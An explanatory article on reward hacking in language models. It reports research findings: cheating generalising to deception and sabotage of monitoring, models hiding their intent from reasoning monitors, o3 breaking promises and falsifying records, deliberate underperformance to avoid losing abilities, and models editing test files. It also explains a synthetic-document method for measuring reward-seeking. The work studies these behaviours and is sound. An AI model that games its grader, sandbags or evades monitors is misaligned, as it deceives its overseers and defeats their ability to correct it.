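Learning to cheat on tests may also make models behave worse elsewhere, which makes the cheating more serious. According to Rogero, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) found that learning to reward hack drastically increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

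A model that earns reward by doing what it knows its developers don't want may learn to treat the grader's approval as separate from the task. Anthropic tried to prevent this by telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. When the model then cheats, it is acting within its instructions, so training is less likely to reinforce a general disregard for what people want.

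*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) shows how such instructions can vary. One version asks the model to cheat whenever it can because this will help the developers find weaknesses, and adds that reward hacking "is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case". Another says only that the model's goal is to pass the grading script. At the other extreme, the instructions say that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use such hacks. Cheating after reading that might teach the model something worse about itself than cheating under the other instructions.

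Rogero calls inoculation prompting the more successful mitigation but notes that researchers have found gaps in it and don't understand well why it works. It is meant to limit what else the model learns from cheating. The cheating itself continues, so developers still have to repair the scoring.

Punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating still rewards cheating that the monitor misses. Rogero and METR both cite evidence that models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning can learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating. Developers face the same problem when they train a model against a lie detector. METR suggested using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring code and fixing them instead of punishing the model.

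For the same reason, METR found some comfort in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had not trained the model against its written reasoning, and the company had caught and reported incidents of misconduct. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

A model can reason a great deal about grading without developing the wider misbehaviour that Anthropic found. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined a period of capabilities-only training for o3, before any safety training. During this period, o3 reasoned more and more about how its work would be scored or monitored. OpenAI ran some of the tests from Anthropic's study on this model and found no misaligned behaviour. The results may differ because successful reward hacking remained very rare during o3's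 training in this period.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that wants to please the grader behaves like one that shares the developers' aims. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed the grader would reward. Their method works as follows:

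1. They used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, about a fictional world. In this world, the grader prefers one style of programming and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents in which the two preferences were swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the results.

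The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. Let $R_1$ be the rate at which a model uses double quotation marks when it believes the grader prefers them, and $R_2$ the rate when it believes the other authority does. The measure is

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model's behavior agrees with the grader. Using log odds makes it possible to compare behaviors that start out common with those that start out rare.

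Simply telling a model in the prompt what the grader prefers could give the wrong result, because the model might recognise the test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users, which made it look aligned, but it did so because it thought graders would reward that choice.

Højmark and colleagues used two conflicting authorities because a model that learns only about the grader may assume that everyone else agrees with the grader. In an early trial, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law required a certain style. The model concluded that the leadership would support EU law and adopted the style.

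To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified which of these each version was trained to please in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

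They then tested four checkpoints (copies saved during o3's capabilities training). On average over 14 sets of tasks, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against each of the other authorities. Preferences among the other authorities changed much less. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, those preferences should have shifted too.

Another experiment used honesty instead of programming style. To complete a task, the model needed access that it could get only by promising a supervisor not to use a particular tool, and it then needed that same tool to finish. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who valued honesty, while the other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise, with $\Delta$ calculated from the percentages:

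| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Promise-breaking fell from 87% to 9% when only the grader's preferences changed. A fixed habit of breaking promises would not produce that drop, so the result is stronger evidence about the model's aims than a count of how often it cheats. The late checkpoint showed a similar change in a test of whether it would falsify safety records. The promise test doesn't measure tampering, because breaking the promise doesn't interfere with the scoring.

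Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks. Both had learned to pass by modifying the test files, which interferes with the measurement. For these models, the researchers measured the difference, in percentage points, between how often a model used a style when the grader preferred it and how often it used the same style when the other authority preferred it.

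| Model | Before it learned to cheat | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned test files, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain the increase. The effect on Kimi K2.5 was much smaller, perhaps because the documents were about OpenAI, which didn't make Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research had also noticed less explicit reasoning about reward in Kimi K2.5 during training.

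The o3 results come from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and from checkpoints without safety training. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. In the promise test, both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. The method is therefore better for comparing models than for measuring how strongly any one model pursues reward.

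### Reward, a passing result or a habit

METR's evaluations don't train the models they test, so cheating there isn't rewarded. A model might still cheat to get a reward it wrongly expects, to make the tests pass, or out of habit because cheating was rewarded in training. Habit is the likely explanation in one METR task, where o3 wrote code in many runs to read the answers from a file, although the task had not supplied any answers. METR counted this as reward hacking because the model had probably learned it in training.

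The promise experiment makes it unlikely that the late o3 checkpoint was acting only out of habit, but it doesn't show whether the model wanted reward or wanted to pass. Højmark and colleagues use "grader" for a reward model in training, a scorer in a test or a monitor in ordinary use. To tell the two motives apart, an experimenter would have to convince a model that a test's result would never affect its training, then see whether it still cheated. This is difficult because OpenAI found that models sometimes use "training" and "evaluation" interchangeably or change their minds about which one they are in.

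A model's written reasoning helps when it states a motive, but the absence of such reasoning proves little. OpenAI compared o3's late checkpoint with the released model, which had also received safety training:

| Test | Reasoning about scoring or oversight, before and after | Misaligned behaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
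| Deliberately doing badly on a test | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In the first test, safety training may have given the model better aims, or it may have taught the model not to write down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI was still trying to find out which. Experiments on a model's activations could help because they don't depend on what the model writes. Højmark and colleagues describe work by Anthropic in which suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. That suggests the model was using this representation, even where its written reasoning did not mention a grader.

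In the second test, the released o3 learned that a high score would have an unwelcome consequence, such as the removal of some of its abilities, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. This is harder to explain as a desire for reward or a passing result, though o3 might have believed that its real grader wanted a low score. But OpenAI concluded that concern about deployment or restrictions on the model's capabilities was at least part of the reason, which would be an aim beyond the score.

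Højmark and colleagues' measure can't distinguish a model that seeks high scores to serve a longer-term aim from one that wants the grader's approval for its own sake. To tell them apart, researchers need situations where a high score works against that aim. The model would also have to believe that the consequences are real, as with Redwood Research's honest test.
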